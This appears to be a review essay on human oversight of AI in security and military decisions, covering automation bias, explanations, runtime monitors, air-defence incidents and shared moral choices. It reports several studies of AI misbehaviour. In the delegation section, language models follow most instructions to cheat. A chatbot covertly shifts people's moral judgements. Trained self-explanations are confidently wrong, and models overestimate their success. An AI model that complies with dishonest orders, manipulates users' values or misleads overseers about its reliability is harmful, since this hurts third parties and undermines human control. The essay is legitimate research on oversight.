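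People are better at predicting an AI system's errors when the cases that are hard for it are also hard for them. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) reports that people can often predict how an AI will misclassify an image, although some of its mistakes baffle them. Expertise may also help. In *SciPredict* (2026), which tested whether language models can predict the results of scientific experiments, human experts rated how difficult and feasible each prediction was. Their ratings tracked the models' accuracy better than the models' own ratings did.

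### Whether explanations help

Even when an AI system explains its answers, people can struggle to tell which ones are wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a model's answer to a question along with its explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They measured the chance that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. Participants scored about 0.6 for each of three models, while the probabilities that the models internally assigned to their answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. The models therefore contained useful information about their own errors that the explanations did not convey. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

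Steyvers and colleagues also tested explanations that opened with phrases such as "I am not sure". When this wording matched the model's internal probability, people judged its answers more accurately, but they did not answer the questions any better themselves. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants who replaced the model's answer with their own were right 33 percent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 percent of those questions. An operator could likewise be right to doubt a crash site and then choose a worse one.

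A supervisor has to predict what a system will do next, and Hong and Roth (2026) tested a similar ability in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They showed 28 people GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to an altered version. Participants were right 61.4 percent of the time without GPT-4's explanation and 63.4 percent with it, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth count the gain in accuracy as a modest benefit, but with 700 predictions in each condition it could easily be chance. The rise in confidence is much larger, and it is a hazard in a supervisor who holds a veto. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible but irrelevant detail in the explanation.

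Researchers disagree about whether better explanations would change this. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that a model's explanations help an observer predict its behaviour on related questions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looked at unusual behaviour and mistakes, and found that ordinary explanations did not help. Training the models to explain themselves helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. The observers in that study were language models, so people might fare differently. Still, its result is the more relevant of the two because unusual behaviour and mistakes are what a supervisor most needs to foresee.

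### Learning a system's weak points

Teaching people where a system fails looks more promising. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked 20 participants whether they would rely on GPT-3.5 for each of 20 exam questions. The participants then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again. Eighteen became better at anticipating the model's errors, and the average improvement was large.

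Some of that gain may come from practice, since the questions were the same and there was no untaught comparison group. On some topics, correct anticipations fell after the lessons, from 64 to 12 percent for moral scenarios and from 50 to 8 percent for machine learning, apparently because participants applied a description to questions it did not fit.

More capable models may also have fewer error patterns for supervisors to learn. Stringham and colleagues searched a set of school mathematics problems for topics on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five such topics, which together accounted for 37.6 percent of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2 percent. Even a supervisor who knew to expect every error on that topic would have no warning of the other 88.8 percent.

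None of these experiments with people used the newest models, which make far fewer mistakes. Fewer mistakes help the missions, but by the arithmetic above, they don't make the supervisor's vetoes more accurate.

### Warnings from the system itself

If people can't foresee the errors, software might flag them, but language models are only moderately good at this. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chances on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success, although most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Improvements in general capability don't seem to fix this quickly. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, a measure that includes how well a system's stated confidence matches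 its results.

A separate monitor may do better. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes one that predicted 91 percent of failures. It raises an alarm when a robot's observations are unfamiliar and its choice of actions is also unusually uncertain. The result is promising, though it isn't directly comparable with the students' 54.2 percent, which comes from a different task. The supervisor would then need to know when to distrust the monitor. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that bad AI predictions tend to make even experts perform worse in safety-critical work, so a false all-clear could do serious damage.

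### Large models in defence

The lunar lander AI had one task and controlled a few engines. Foundation models, which developers train on vast datasets for many uses, are much harder to supervise. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) examines what this means for defence, where supervision was already failing with simpler machines. The US Patriot missile system has a history of firing on friendly forces and detecting targets that did not exist. An Army investigation found unclear procedures for autonomous operation, missing training standards, and operators who commonly lost track of what was in the air.

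Tsamados and colleagues describe a vicious circle behind such failures. Operators who seldom need to act lose skill and attention, so they respond badly when something goes wrong. Their organisation then concludes that people are the weak point and automates more.

Foundation models make errors even harder to foresee. They process too much data too fast for anyone to check in real time, and they are poor at detecting and reporting what they cannot do. A display that showed enough of their workings to support a judgement would probably overwhelm the person reading it. Operators who feel they have little influence over the outcome also monitor it less closely and feel less responsible for it.

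The most serious problem for prediction is that these models can respond differently to the same request, and the range of possible responses is almost unlimited. Unlike the students, who knew what a good landing looked like, a supervisor may therefore have no clear idea of what normal behaviour looks like, which makes it hard to spot the start of a failure.

Tsamados and colleagues propose replacing supervision with teaming, in which people and AI systems train together repeatedly, divide tasks flexibly and develop shared conventions. They have not shown that this works in practice, and they call for extensive testing. Training together would give operators what the students lacked, long experience of one system's successes and failures. But team members also need to know what to expect of each other, and Tsamados and colleagues think this is probably the hardest requirement for foundation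 models to meet, partly because the models are so unpredictable. A more modest option is to simplify the system or the place where it works, as with the field kept empty near the stadium, so that the operator has fewer possible failures to foresee.

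## How people respond to AI advice on the use of force

An operator who suspects the system is wrong still has to act on that suspicion. At the stadium, this means overruling software that has usually been right, within seconds, and answering for the result. People in this position can wrongly accept the system's advice or wrongly reject it.

### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy or the available evidence warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides it into two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction, as when the stadium operator confirms a crash site full of people. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm,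 as when the operator misses a second drone that the software did not flag.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist told pilots with an engine fire to shut down the wrong engine. Although the cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist, 75 percent of the pilots followed it. With a traditional checklist, 25 percent made the same mistake.

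Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form of the bias from a strong one. In the weak form, people don't look at easily available contrary evidence. In the strong form, they look at it and follow the system anyway. Their example of the strong form is an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 estimates made with AI help, about 7 percent, the experts replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one from the AI.

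The two forms need different remedies. A clearer display may help an operator who isn't looking at the camera feed, but it will do little for one who has seen the crowd and assumes that the software is more reliable than their own judgment. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude people who had no realistic chance to check, so they would exclude an operator with three seconds to decide.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting automated advice that is better than the alternative. It often begins after people see a machine err, even if the machine still outperforms them.

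Greater accuracy does not eliminate automation bias and may make it worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A plausible reason is that checking stops seeming worth the effort when, for example, 999 out of 1,000 checks find no error.

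Results may still improve overall even when supervisors catch fewer errors. Suppose one system errs in 10 percent of cases and its supervisor catches half of the errors, while another errs in 1 percent and its supervisor catches none. Five percent of decisions go wrong with the first system and 1 percent with the second, so the second is safer even though its supervisor adds nothing to its safety.

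### A robot that disagreed at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how far people would follow an adviser whose advice was worthless. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight aerial photographs, each for about two thirds of a second. Four were marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried and how confident they were.

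A robot then gave its own answer, which contradicted the participant's in half of the rounds, regardless of whether the participant was right. The participant answered again and finally chose whether to fire a missile. Participants completed twelve rounds and never learned whether they had been right. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also explained that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so never firing was not a safe choice.

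In the first experiment, students faced a life-sized humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen. Its physical presence made no difference to their decisions. The second experiment, conducted online with American adults, used three virtual robots, ranging from the talking humanoid to a machine that displayed its assessments in a text box.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
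| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Identifications kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions to kill or spare reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

Participants' first answers were mostly right, so the robot was mostly wrong when it disagreed. Participants would have kept their original accuracy by ignoring every objection, but in the second experiment their accuracy fell below chance. They reversed 65.1 percent of their answers for the text box and 67.9 percent for the humanoid, so the robot's manner made little difference.

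Participants who kept their first answer when the robot disagreed had been more confident in it, and those who rated the robot as more intelligent deferred to it more often. Participants were also less willing to change their answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian". Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad advice to harm someone more than bad advice to refrain.

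This is probably not automation bias in Jovchevski and colleagues' sense, because the marked photograph had gone and participants could check the robot's advice only against a brief memory. The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so they cannot show whether people deferred to the robot because it was a machine or would have deferred to any partner who seemed competent. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real target identification, and they call for tests on people with military, police or medical experience. Still, the results show that answering first does not protect people from bad advice if they are unsure of their answer.

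### A little knowledge of AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) included human advisers. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail.

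Respondents first practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned whether each answer was right. In the ten rounds that followed, they saw only part of each aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then offered a recommendation, and respondents could change their answer. In the others, they received no advice and their first answer stood. The survey described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing and training. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

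Horowitz and Kahn combined respondents' factual knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into a single score. They estimated how likely people with each score were to change their answer after AI advice, holding other characteristics constant. The probability was 20 percent at the lowest score, rose to a peak of 25 percent, and fell to 16 percent at the highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. In their view, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot have learned when to check it.

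The curve measures how often people changed their answers, which includes people who used the advice well by switching from a wrong answer to a right one. Better evidence for the theory comes from respondents who had done badly during practice. When an algorithm's advice led them to switch, about 50 percent of those with little AI background ended up with the right answer, compared with nearly 70 percent of those with the most. But few people were near the top of the scale, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 respondents answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

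Confidence in one's own skill mattered about as much. Respondents who got every practice aircraft wrong changed more than 25 percent of their answers after AI advice, while those with perfect scores changed 18 percent. Respondents who distrusted AI in general paid little attention to how thoroughly the algorithm had been tested. Telling a sceptical operator about a system's test results may therefore have little effect.

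### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who will become army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also no older than 25 and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
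| Changed answer, well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (easier rounds) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice (easier rounds) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The overall rates of changing answers are higher in the paper's summary statistics, at 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public. With either set of figures, the cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the public.

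Kahn and colleagues based their figures on right and wrong AI advice only on the easier rounds, where respondents could confirm the answer by looking at the aircraft. These figures are percentages of trials with right and wrong advice combined. A separate model covers only the trials where the advice was wrong, and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and knowledge of it. In that model, the predicted chance of following the wrong advice was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. The cadets' odds of being misled were about 61 percent lower.

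Both groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, so whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to take good advice. However, this rate may not measure aversion. Correct advice can contradict only a person whose first answer was wrong. If cadets rejected such advice in 44.4 percent of trials, they must have been wrong at first in at least that many, although they had answered 77 percent correctly in practice. Time pressure might explain the drop in accuracy, but the count may also include people who were already right and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

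They think the cadets were better calibrated because of their education. West Point teaches all its students about military technology and AI, and trains them to make decisions with serious consequences. The cadets knew more about AI than the public sample. They were more enthusiastic about its benefits, but more of them worried about its dangers and fewer thought it was more accurate than people. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whereas the description made almost no difference to the public. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made no significant difference to either group. The cadets' response to testing was sensible given how the survey described the advisers, although the advice from every adviser was equally random.

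A simpler explanation may be that the cadets had more reason to stand by their answers because they were much better at identifying aircraft. The public sample did barely better than chance, even in practice. The gap between the groups remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores, which counts against this explanation. But the adjustment also included AI knowledge, which did not predict who followed wrong advice, so it does not directly support the idea that AI education made the difference. A model of this kind can, however, miss an effect that rises and then falls, as Horowitz and Kahn's curve does.

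The survey also cannot separate the effects of training from those of selection. West Point chooses its students, and nobody tested these cadets before they arrived. Only 236 of the 529 invited cadets took part, for a small amount of course credit, and these volunteers may have been more interested or careful than the rest. The public sample came from nine countries and had answered three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. None of the cadets was under fire, tired or responsible for a real aircraft. The design could not measure errors of omission, since the adviser never failed to give a needed warning.

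### Soldiers who discounted the machine

Two other studies of military personnel found little sign of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky and two colleagues, tested a replica of a real targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026), but more detailed information closed the gap.

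A lower approval rate for AI advice is a mistake only if the AI's information was as good as the officers'. Closing the gap is not necessarily an improvement, since Steyvers and colleagues found that explanations can raise confidence without improving judgement. Shereshevsky calls for caution because this is a single study with clear limitations.

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, studied 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each watched 12 filmed encounters of about 20 seconds, in which a person approached friendly troops carrying, for example, a rifle or a camera, and used a mouse to shoot or hold fire. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong. Whether right or wrong, the labels made no detectable difference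 to decisions, apparently because the trainees trusted their own eyes. With only 81 people, the study could have missed a small effect.

### Why the results differ

Part of the difference between these results comes from how the researchers counted. Holbrook and colleagues' reversal rates cover only cases where the robot disagreed with the participant. Horowitz and Kahn's respondents changed 23 percent of their answers after receiving advice, but that figure includes advice that agreed with them. Because the advice was random, it should have contradicted them about half the time. If they almost never changed an answer that the adviser supported, as in Holbrook's experiments, they changed their answers in roughly 46 percent of disagreements, which is much closer to Holbrook's 58 and 67 percent.

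The evidence available to participants probably explains much of the remaining difference. People gave way most often when they could check the advice only against memory. The cadets could usually compare the aircraft with a guide, and the Australian trainees could see the rifle or the camera. Their military background may also have helped, but no study gave soldiers and civilians both kinds of task, so it is hard to say how much.

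If this is right, operators will resist bad advice best when they have independent evidence to check it against. The stadium operator may have a camera view of a proposed crash site but no way to check the predicted flight path, and so might catch a bad choice of site but accept a bad prediction a few seconds later.

Holbrook's participants followed the robot's advice less readily when it favoured killing than when it favoured restraint. The Israeli personnel approved strikes less readily when the information came from a machine than when it came from an officer. Either kind of caution can protect civilians when the machine wrongly identifies a target, but not when it wrongly clears a real threat. In air defence, restraint can also cause harm.

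In the West Point study and the two studies before it, all the advice was random and came after people had given their own answers. In a real supervised system, the machine usually gives its advice first and is usually right. Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that such accuracy makes people less critical. A cadet who resists ten rounds of unreliable advice may behave differently after a thousand correct alerts.

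### The Patriot and the *Vincennes*

Both kinds of failure have occurred with such systems in air defence. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them. Both can identify a threat and fire without human input, or leave either step to a person.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries misclassified and shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. According to the CSET brief by Kahn and colleagues, in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents a person confirmed the engagement, as the Patriot's operating mode required. Jovchevski and colleagues add that the operators followed the system's classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. If so, the operators showed the strong form of automation bias.

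In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with the AEGIS combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to CSET, the system correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship the year before.

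The West Point study treats the *Vincennes* as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected a correct output. The CSET brief says that the crew did not seem to recognise the information, which would mean they misread the display under stress rather than distrusted it. Giving a crew reason to trust the system addresses aversion, but preventing misreading requires a clearer display and practice under pressure.

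### What training and doctrine change

The Army and Navy gave operators of similar machines very different instructions. Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default because a ballistic missile leaves little time to decide. Critics said that crews learned by rote drills instead of practising judgement. The Patriot had also performed well in the 1991 Gulf War. CSET concludes that operators had learned to react quickly and trust the system without question. The default, which was designed for missiles, may therefore have contributed to the deaths of aircraft crews.

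The Navy tended to rely on human judgement. Several qualified sailors help identify a radar contact, and they can do so manually even while AEGIS is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might malfunction. But it also told crews to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and it did not give the correct response, so teaching people to doubt a machine does not necessarily make them slower to fire.

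The comparison shows that the technology alone does not determine how much control the operator has. The Army could have kept the same Patriot and changed the default mode, the drills and the number of people who had to agree. But a few disasters in different wars cannot show which service had the better approach, and both systems have decades of successful use.

A more recent case shows how much depends on the people around the operator. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistook two American jets returning from Yemen for anti-ship missiles and fired at both, Task & Purpose reports. It shot one down and narrowly missed the other. The U.S. Navy partly blamed a lack of training between the ship and the rest of its strike group. It also cited a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, the naval term for crew members speaking up when they see a mistake (Breaking Defense, 2025). Air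 Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that failed equipment contributed. These findings do not establish whether the crew trusted a machine too much or too little, but training one operator to be sceptical would not have fixed all of these problems.

Experience alone does not reliably keep people from overtrusting AI advice. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones, and another in which wrong AI advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate. People who work with a dependable system for years may learn that checking it is a waste of time. Training would have to include situations that routine work does not provide, such as realistic false alarms and missed threats, with feedback afterwards. Kahn and colleagues at CSET recommend qualification standards for users, with requalification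 where appropriate, and regular reviews of policy as the technology changes. Holbrook and colleagues suggest changing the procedure too, for example by requiring a period of deliberation before the AI's advice appears, or by showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which measures of this kind reduced overtrust, though the participants were planning healthy meals, not making decisions about the use of force.

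In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) argues that armed forces are unusually well placed to do this because they control their people's training and procedures. No study reviewed here has randomly assigned soldiers to such training and measured whether it reduces either mistake. A good programme would also have to teach people when not to intervene. For example, the Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers, because the flight computer sets the climb more reliably and manual corrections make a crash more likely.

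## How people and AI share ethical decisions

In the aircraft experiments, advice was either right or wrong because each aircraft belonged to one side or the other. Many security decisions have no single correct answer. An operator and an AI system can agree on the facts and still favour different crash sites, as in the example of the house and the road. A supervisor's performance is harder to judge in such cases because there are no clear errors to count.

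### Certainty against numbers

Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues tested how people make such choices with help from a human or an AI in *Capable but Amoral?* (2022). The stadium example comes from their experiment, which also includes a rescue scenario. An explosion at a chemical factory has released toxic gas, and a drone carrying gas masks can reach only one place in time. The operator must choose between an 83 percent chance of saving 34 people, a 51 percent chance of saving 87, and a 48 percent chance of saving 92.

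Multiplying the number of people by the probability gives the expected number saved, which is the average over many missions of the same kind. The table assumes that a mission saves either everyone at the site or nobody.

| Option | Expected number | Chance that the number is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 83% chance, 34 people | 28.2 | 17% |
| 51% chance, 87 people | 44.4 | 49% |
| 48% chance, 92 people | 44.2 | 52% |

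The rescue most likely to succeed is at the site with 34 people, but the highest expected number saved is at the site with 87. An operator who chooses the 34 gives up about 16 expected lives to cut the chance of saving nobody from 49 percent to 17 percent. Whether that is a good trade is a value judgment. A rescue service writing a standing rule has a strong reason to maximize the expected number saved, because over 100 such missions, choosing the 87 would save about 4,400 people and choosing the 34 about 2,800. An operator with one emergency and one drone can't rely on the average in the same way.

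Now suppose the drone with the bomb is approaching the stadium, and the figures are the same except that each percentage is the chance of killing the people at a crash site. Crashing at the site with 34 people causes the fewest expected deaths but is the most likely to kill someone. Crashing at the site with 92 is the least likely to kill anyone. The site with 87 had the highest expected number saved in the rescue, so it now has the highest expected number killed, and none of the obvious rules favours it.

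An order to "play it safe" would therefore send the rescue drone to the 34 people. In the attack, the same order could mean choosing the 34, where the fewest deaths are expected, or the 92, where the operator has the best chance of killing no one. Tolmeijer and colleagues recommend that when time is short, an AI system tell the operator which value guided its advice.

### Human experts and AI experts

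The 428 participants, recruited online from the general public, played drone operators in a simulation with a training phase and a mentor. Some did the rescue and others did the air defence. Each made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI expert, in random order, and had 30 seconds for each decision. The expert advised some participants, while for the rest the expert decided and the participant could veto the decision. Participants were all told that they were ultimately responsible for the outcome.

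Both experts were characters in the simulation, and their advice followed the same pattern. They recommended the option with the highest chance of success in two of the four decisions and the option with the highest expected benefit in the other two. They never recommended an option with a clearly low chance of success or a clearly low expected benefit.

| | Human expert | AI expert |
|---|---|---|
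| Overall trust | 5.11 | 5.36 |
| Capacity trust | 5.15 | 5.66 |
| Moral trust | 5.00 | 4.46 |
| Responsibility for collateral damage (1 to 7) | 4.39 | 2.64 |
| Participants choosing another option, decision 1 | 50% | 52% |
| Decision 2 | 49% | 55% |
| Decision 3 | 46% | 39% |
| Decision 4 | 43% | 38% |

Participants considered the AI more capable and the human more moral, even though the two gave equally good advice. Many thought moral trust didn't apply to a machine at all. The questionnaire let them mark a quality such as sincerity or integrity as not fitting the expert, and on average about 121 participants did so for each moral quality of the AI, compared with about 45 for the human. The AI's moral score of 4.46 excludes those answers.

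Lower moral trust did not make people overrule the AI more often. Over the four decisions, they rejected the human's choice 47 percent of the time on average and the AI's 46 percent. The paper's abstract states that people accepted the AI's recommendations and decisions more often than the human's, but this was true only of the last two decisions. Even for those two, the statistics are puzzling, because a five-point gap in the fourth decision counts as highly significant while a six-point gap in the second does not count as significant.

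These figures may also overstate how much either expert influenced participants. A participant who ignored the expert and always chose the option with the best expected number would still have matched the expert in two of the four decisions, and so would seem to rely on the expert half the time. In the first two decisions, participants accepted between 45 and 51 percent of the experts' choices, about what we would expect if nobody had listened. By the fourth decision, acceptance had risen to 57 percent for the human and 62 percent for the AI, so the experts may have gained some influence by then.

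Because the advice was never bad, the experiment can't show whether participants would have stopped a terrible choice. It can't detect automation bias or algorithm aversion either, since both require that one answer be better than another.

Whether the expert advised or decided made no significant difference to trust or reliance. Tolmeijer and colleagues infer that the formal level of control may matter less than people expect, as long as a human is responsible in the end. Their design gives only weak support for this. In both arrangements, the expert's choice was the default on screen, and participants who disagreed had to pick something else. The researchers also excluded 47 people who failed to decide in time. That makes sense for comparing choices, but it removes the cases where the two arrangements differ. If the operator doesn't answer, a decider's choice goes ahead, while an adviser's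 recommendation has no effect.

Participants held themselves equally responsible for collateral damage whether they worked with a human or an AI expert. They rated the AI much less responsible than the human expert, with the AI's programmer (3.69) and seller (3.81) in between. These ratings reflect public opinion, and theories of blame may assign responsibility differently. Still, the ratings suggest that people who work with an AI expert look for a person behind the AI to hold responsible.

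### Moral advice that gives reasons

People's stated views of a machine's morality thus seem to be a poor guide to whether they will follow it. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a machine's moral opinions influenced people considerably, provided it gave reasons.

The study adapts the psychologist Solomon Asch's work on conformity, in which people went along with a group that was plainly wrong. The 165 participants, in Russia, faced 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. In 12 of them, the answers they heard before giving their own went against what an uninfluenced control group typically chose. One group heard these answers on a video call from people secretly working for the researchers. A second group heard them from what they believed was an AI but was actually a set of recordings in a robotic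 voice. A third heard the same kind of recordings with a sentence or two of justification added, such as an appeal to the principle of minimising harm.

Venerina and colleagues conclude that an AI that explains its answers influences moral choices about as much as a human majority does. On an index where a lower score means more conformity, the group that heard other people on a call scored 1.12, the group that heard the AI's reasons scored 1.23, and the group that heard only the AI's answers scored 1.56. The people on the call gave no reasons, so the experiment did not test whether the AI's reasons would have been as influential, or more so, coming from a person.

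It is also unclear how much of this influence is bad. Changing one's mind about a dilemma after hearing a good argument may be sound thinking, unlike calling a friendly aircraft hostile because a machine did. Still, a sentence or two of philosophical vocabulary is a weak reason to reverse a judgement about who should die. Researchers usually cannot check whether an explanation has made someone's moral judgement more accurate, as they can with factual questions. When Steyvers and colleagues studied factual questions, they found that longer explanations mostly made people more confident rather than more accurate.

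People may not notice the influence either. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 participants rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements and four with a neutral one. The persuasive chatbot made their judgements stricter or more lenient, as instructed, and the shift was larger two weeks later, though their views on punishment did not change. The neutral chatbot had no effect. Participants were unaware of the attempt to persuade them and rated the two chatbots as equally convincing, so asking them about the chatbots would not have revealed the effect.

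The study was small, and its conversations were unhurried, unlike decisions in an operations room. If the effect carries over to that setting, an operator who spent months with one advisory system might gradually adopt its way of weighing certainty against numbers. The operator would then veto fewer of the system's choices, and to observers this would look like well-founded trust.

### Telling a machine what to do

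People also share ethical decisions with machines by giving them instructions, as commanders do when they set a system's rules before a mission. The form of the instructions can affect what people are willing to ask for. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a simple test of honesty. Participants watched ten rolls of a die and reported the results. For each roll, they earned the number they reported in cents, so they could earn more by lying.

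In the first study, 597 people either reported die rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. Some gave the program explicit rules, such as what to report after a three. Others chose whether it would learn from example reports that were honest, somewhat inflated or always six. A third group turned a dial with seven settings from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second study repeated the test with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, and the results were nearly the same.

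| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | About 75% |
| Choice of example data | About 50% |
| Goal on a dial | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make it morally easier to cheat, because people can get a dishonest result without spelling it out. Part of the steep fall in honesty probably comes from how the researchers counted it. Only one of the seven dial settings qualified as honest, so a person who turned the dial at random would have counted as honest about 14 percent of the time. The main findings held when the researchers used the size of the reported rolls instead, so the counting doesn't explain everything.

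Lying for a few cents is very different from making a decision about lives, so the percentages should not be carried over, but the mechanism is more relevant. A commander who has to write "accept an 83 percent chance of killing 34 people" knows what the order means, while one who moves a slider from "caution" towards "mission success" may authorise the same strike without having put it into words. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues require that people know when a decision has moral weight, which is partly a requirement about how such controls are designed.

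Köbis and colleagues then let participants write instructions in ordinary language, for a human or for a language model. In the die task, people did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked humans to. In a second task, people could evade a tax that went to the Red Cross. They intended the machine to declare 82.9 percent of their income and the human 85 percent. The larger difference was in how often the agents complied. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 60 percent in the tax task and 95 percent in the die task.

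Cheating fell most when the researchers added an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls to the end of the participant's instructions. General reminders about honesty and fairness did less, which suggests that one broad principle won't cover every situation. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. A force that replaces a subordinate with software may lose someone who would have refused a bad order.

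Other experiments on delegation had less worrying results. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), participants handed about 41 percent of their decisions to a language model when their partners could not tell, but this did not reduce what people earned. They also treated the model no less generously when a partner had chosen to use it than when it had replaced the partner at random. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports that delegating can make people more cooperative in a game where a group has to avert a shared loss. The moral effect of delegation seems to depend on the task and on how people give their instructions.

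People's stated preferences also differ from their behaviour. In Köbis and colleagues' language experiments, 74 percent of participants said, after trying both doing the task themselves and delegating it, that they would rather do it themselves in future. But in the earlier study that offered a choice, about half delegated. The comparison is loose because the studies used different people and interfaces, but it is a reason to doubt that people who say they want to keep control will do so.

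### Measuring control in a triage ward

If opinions are unreliable, researchers need other ways to tell whether a person controls a shared decision. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), at the Dutch research organisation TNO, propose three measures in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*. *Subjective control* is whether people feel in control and are content with the decisions afterwards. *Normative control* is whether the team's decisions follow an outside authority's guidelines. *Moral control* is whether the decisions follow the person's own values.

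They tried the measures on 21 people without medical training, who played doctors in a simulated pandemic. In each round, 16 patients arrived in quick succession, and the team had to send each one to intensive care, a hospital ward or home. There were three intensive-care beds and six ward beds. The experiment took place in February 2021, when Dutch hospitals feared they might have to ration care.

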